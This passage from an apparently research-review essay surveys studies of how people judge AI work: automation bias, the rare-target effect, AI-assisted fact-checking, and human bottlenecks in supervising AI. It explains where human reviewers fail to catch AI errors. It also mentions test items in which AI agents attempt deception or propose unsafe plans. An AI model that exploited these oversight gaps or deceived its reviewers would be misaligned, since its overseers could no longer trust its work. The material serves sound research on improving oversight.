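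The effect of time is harder to isolate. In the study of silent defects, people who succeeded had spent longer on the task, but part of that time went on the repair. Patent offices provide better evidence, though it concerns human work. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research which found that they then search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Having less time therefore seems to make reviewers more willing to accept work. But later experiments with AI assistance show that more time doesn't always help.

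People can misjudge AI work by trusting it too much or too little. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment were meant to make the radiologists more trusting, but every group saw them, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the errors. Naito also cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated, whether or not it was true. A reviewer with that attitude would wrongly reject more work.

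### Whether the person or the AI is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on working with AI. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

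The meta-analysis reports differences as Hedges' *g*, in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison varied with the type of task and with who was better:

| Type of experiment | Human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
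|---|---|
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | 0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 |

Judging finished AI work is usually a decision task, so the loss on decision tasks is the more relevant result. The difference between decision and creation tasks is statistically significant, but only about 10% of the results came from creation tasks.

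One group of experiments illustrates the effect of relative ability by using the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. That is 17 points above the AI's own accuracy, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

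This only partly supports the alternative explanation, because relative ability depends on the person and the AI as well as the task. Relative ability also overlaps with the five properties. For example, people may be poor at spotting fake reviews because they don't know what distinguishes them from real ones (unknown dynamics) and can't find out whether the writer stayed at the hotel (partial observability).

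The meta-analysis didn't find that explanations, displays of the AI's confidence or the type of participant significantly affected overall performance. But an explanation could have helped people accept right answers while also making them accept wrong ones, leaving no net effect.

#### What later studies add

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure comes from only 171 results.

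Some details differ. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone, and online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. According to the paper, these features overlap across studies, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of any one of them. For example, the AI's lead over people was much larger in decision tasks than in creation tasks, so a difference between the two types of task may really be a difference in relative ability. The researchers themselves checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

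### Mistakes that become rare

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which is known as the prevalence effect or rare-target effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people who label data. As targets became more common, people missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. Combining several people's judgements reduced both errors in most conditions. But when only 10% of items were targets, adding judgements increased the share of targets missed, because most people missed them and outvoted those who didn't.

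When people check AI work, the targets are the AI's mistakes. Signal detection theory shows why even a sensible evaluator might miss more of them as they become rarer. Suppose an evaluator has a *d′* of 1.0, knows how often the AI is wrong and wants as many correct verdicts as possible. If the AI is wrong half the time, the best threshold is in the middle (*c* = 0). If it is usually right, a slightly suspicious output is still probably fine, so the evaluator should accept it. With *w* for the share of outputs that are wrong, the best threshold is

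*c* = −ln((1 − *w*)/*w*) / *d′*

| Wrong outputs in 100 | Best *c* | Share of wrong outputs accepted | Share of right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 31% | 69% | 15 |
| 20 | −1.4 | 81% | 97% | 16 |
| 5 | −2.9 | 99% | Almost 100% | 5 |

The false acceptance rate rises from 31% to 99%, even though the evaluator is equally able in every row and none of the five properties changes. The number of wrong outputs accepted still falls eventually, because the AI produces so few. An evaluator who considers a missed error much worse than a false alarm should set a stricter threshold, but should still loosen it as errors become rarer.

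In many of the experiments on evaluators, a quarter to a half of the outputs were wrong. If the rare-target effect applies to people checking AI work, those experiments underestimate the false acceptance rate in workplaces where the AI is usually right.

The evidence that people miss more errors as AI becomes more accurate is so far indirect. Naito infers from earlier research on automation and rare targets that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the error rate, but the reviewer was an AI model checking short financial reports. The model checked more when told that errors were more common, which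 doesn't show that people would.

As AI improves, its errors should become subtler as well as rarer, because the obvious ones tend to disappear first. Rarity should mainly shift *c*, so reviewers miss even errors they would once have caught, while subtlety should lower *d′*. Planting identical errors at different rates would isolate the effect of rarity.

### Help that improves fact-checking, and help that misleads

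An organisation can change how its reviewers work by giving them an AI assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers then at Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of help are useful for checking facts. It used 1,918 sentences that careful raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate, all taken from answers by Google's Gemini models. A separate AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as final, and used the share of runs that agreed as the assistant's confidence.

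The assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the assistant raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

New groups of raters then judged the difficult sentences, each with a different part of the assistant's output. The researchers compared their accuracy on sentences where the assistant's verdict was right and where it was wrong:

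| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a significant change |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without assistance |
| The same, plus confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than without assistance |
| Reasoning and evidence for two opposing verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

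Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. If agreeing with the assistant's verdict counts as accepting it, they also raised *d′* from roughly 0.9 to 1.2, which means people got better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but they also led people to follow it when it was wrong. When the researchers gave the difficult sentences to a larger group with search results and quotations and took majority votes, the whole system's accuracy rose to 91.3%.

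In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the full output with the assistant's confidence made raters less accurate. The raters had probably improved with practice, although the better ones may also have been more likely to keep taking part. The effect of assistance thus depends on the reviewers' skill as well as on what the assistant shows them.

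A larger study points to the same risk in safety work. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including attempts at deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. One form of assistance showed raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The other split the task into smaller parts, many of which the AI had already filled in. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters:

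| Assistance | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on items the AI got wrong, without and with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – |
| Several possible answers | 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller parts | 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. They also accepted 19% and 15% of the detailed unsafe plans with the two kinds of assistance, compared with 10% without help. Working substantially longer did not consistently improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the gap.

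Both studies show that people's errors on the same material can depend on how it is presented. This only partly supports the alternative to the five properties. Search results give raters information they didn't have, so reduced partial observability could also explain their benefit. The harm from adding a verdict fits automation bias better, because those raters saw the same evidence and more.

### Five human bottlenecks

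Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and their collaborators have proposed a list that starts with people instead of tasks. In 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, named five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. The list is a research agenda for making human feedback more reliable, and the authors did not propose it as a way to forecast errors. But it can be compared with the five task properties:

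| Human bottleneck | Closest task property | How far they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise-limited verification | Unknown dynamics | Nearly the same cause, described from the person's side |
| Limited attention and throughput | Partial observability, sequential dependence | Partly the same, but attention also varies when the task doesn't |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Stochasticity, sequential dependence | The property creates the difficulty, and the bottleneck limits how well people deal with it |
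| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | None | Predicts different verdicts on the same work |
| Plural and contested values | None | Predicts disagreement about what counts as good work |

Expertise-limited verification adds little to unknown dynamics as a predictor, because both predict the same errors and the remedy for both is to teach reviewers the rules or find someone who knows them.

If reviewers miss errors because their attention is limited, they should catch more with a smaller queue or earlier in the day, even when they already have all the information. Partial observability would not explain this improvement. Casper and colleagues also list the two problems separately.

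Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if something had been different. Judging a gamble fairly requires imagining the outcomes that didn't occur, and finding the step that ruined an agent's run requires imagining the run with that step corrected. Chance and dependence between steps make such reasoning necessary, so these two properties and the counterfactual reasoning bottleneck should predict errors in many of the same tasks. Unlike the two properties, the bottleneck also implies that people who are better at imagining alternatives will make fewer errors on the same task.

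Biased judgement includes influences that the five properties don't cover. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues give three examples from psychology in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*: an irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, a number seen earlier can pull their estimates towards it, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. Automation bias and the rare-target effect would also fit here, because both can change a person's verdict on the same work.

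People with different values may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was too blunt. Their disagreement doesn't count as misjudgement because there is no agreed ground truth, but a study that treats one person's view as the truth would record the other's as an error.

None of the bottlenecks closely matches adversarial pressure, because they are human limits and adversarial pressure comes from how developers train or instruct the AI. Those limits can explain why people overlook certain errors, but they aren't enough to predict that training will make those errors more common.

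### Several causes in one long task

Either list is hard to test because the causes tend to occur together. Suppose a company finds that its staff approve more wrong results after an agent works for 50 steps than after it works for five. The longer run has more steps that depend on each other, but it also leaves more of the work out of sight, takes longer to check and is more likely to involve something the reviewer doesn't know. These causes are confounded, so the difference could come from any one of them or from several at once.

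To see how misleading this can be, suppose that length itself has no effect. Reviewers accept 30% of wrong results when they can see all the relevant evidence and 60% when they can't. They can see it in 90% of short runs but only 20% of long ones. The false acceptance rates are then

short runs: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%

long runs: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%

Length appears to add 21 percentage points to the share of wrong results that reviewers accept. If the company compares only runs where reviewers could see all the evidence, the difference disappears, because they accept 30% of wrong results from both short and long runs. The same could happen with the time available for each step or the reviewer's familiarity with the subject. If reviewers always see all the evidence in short runs and never in long ones, the company can't make this comparison, however many runs it collects.

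Records from ordinary use may contain few long runs. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Length could still be useful for forecasting. If reviewers usually see less of the evidence in long runs, a company can reasonably expect them to make more errors on those runs, even without knowing why. But the company needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. In this example, splitting a 50-step run into ten shorter ones would change nothing if reviewers still lacked the evidence. Showing them the evidence would cut the false acceptance rate for long runs from 54% to 30%. Long runs would then be no worse than short ones, so length would no longer predict errors.
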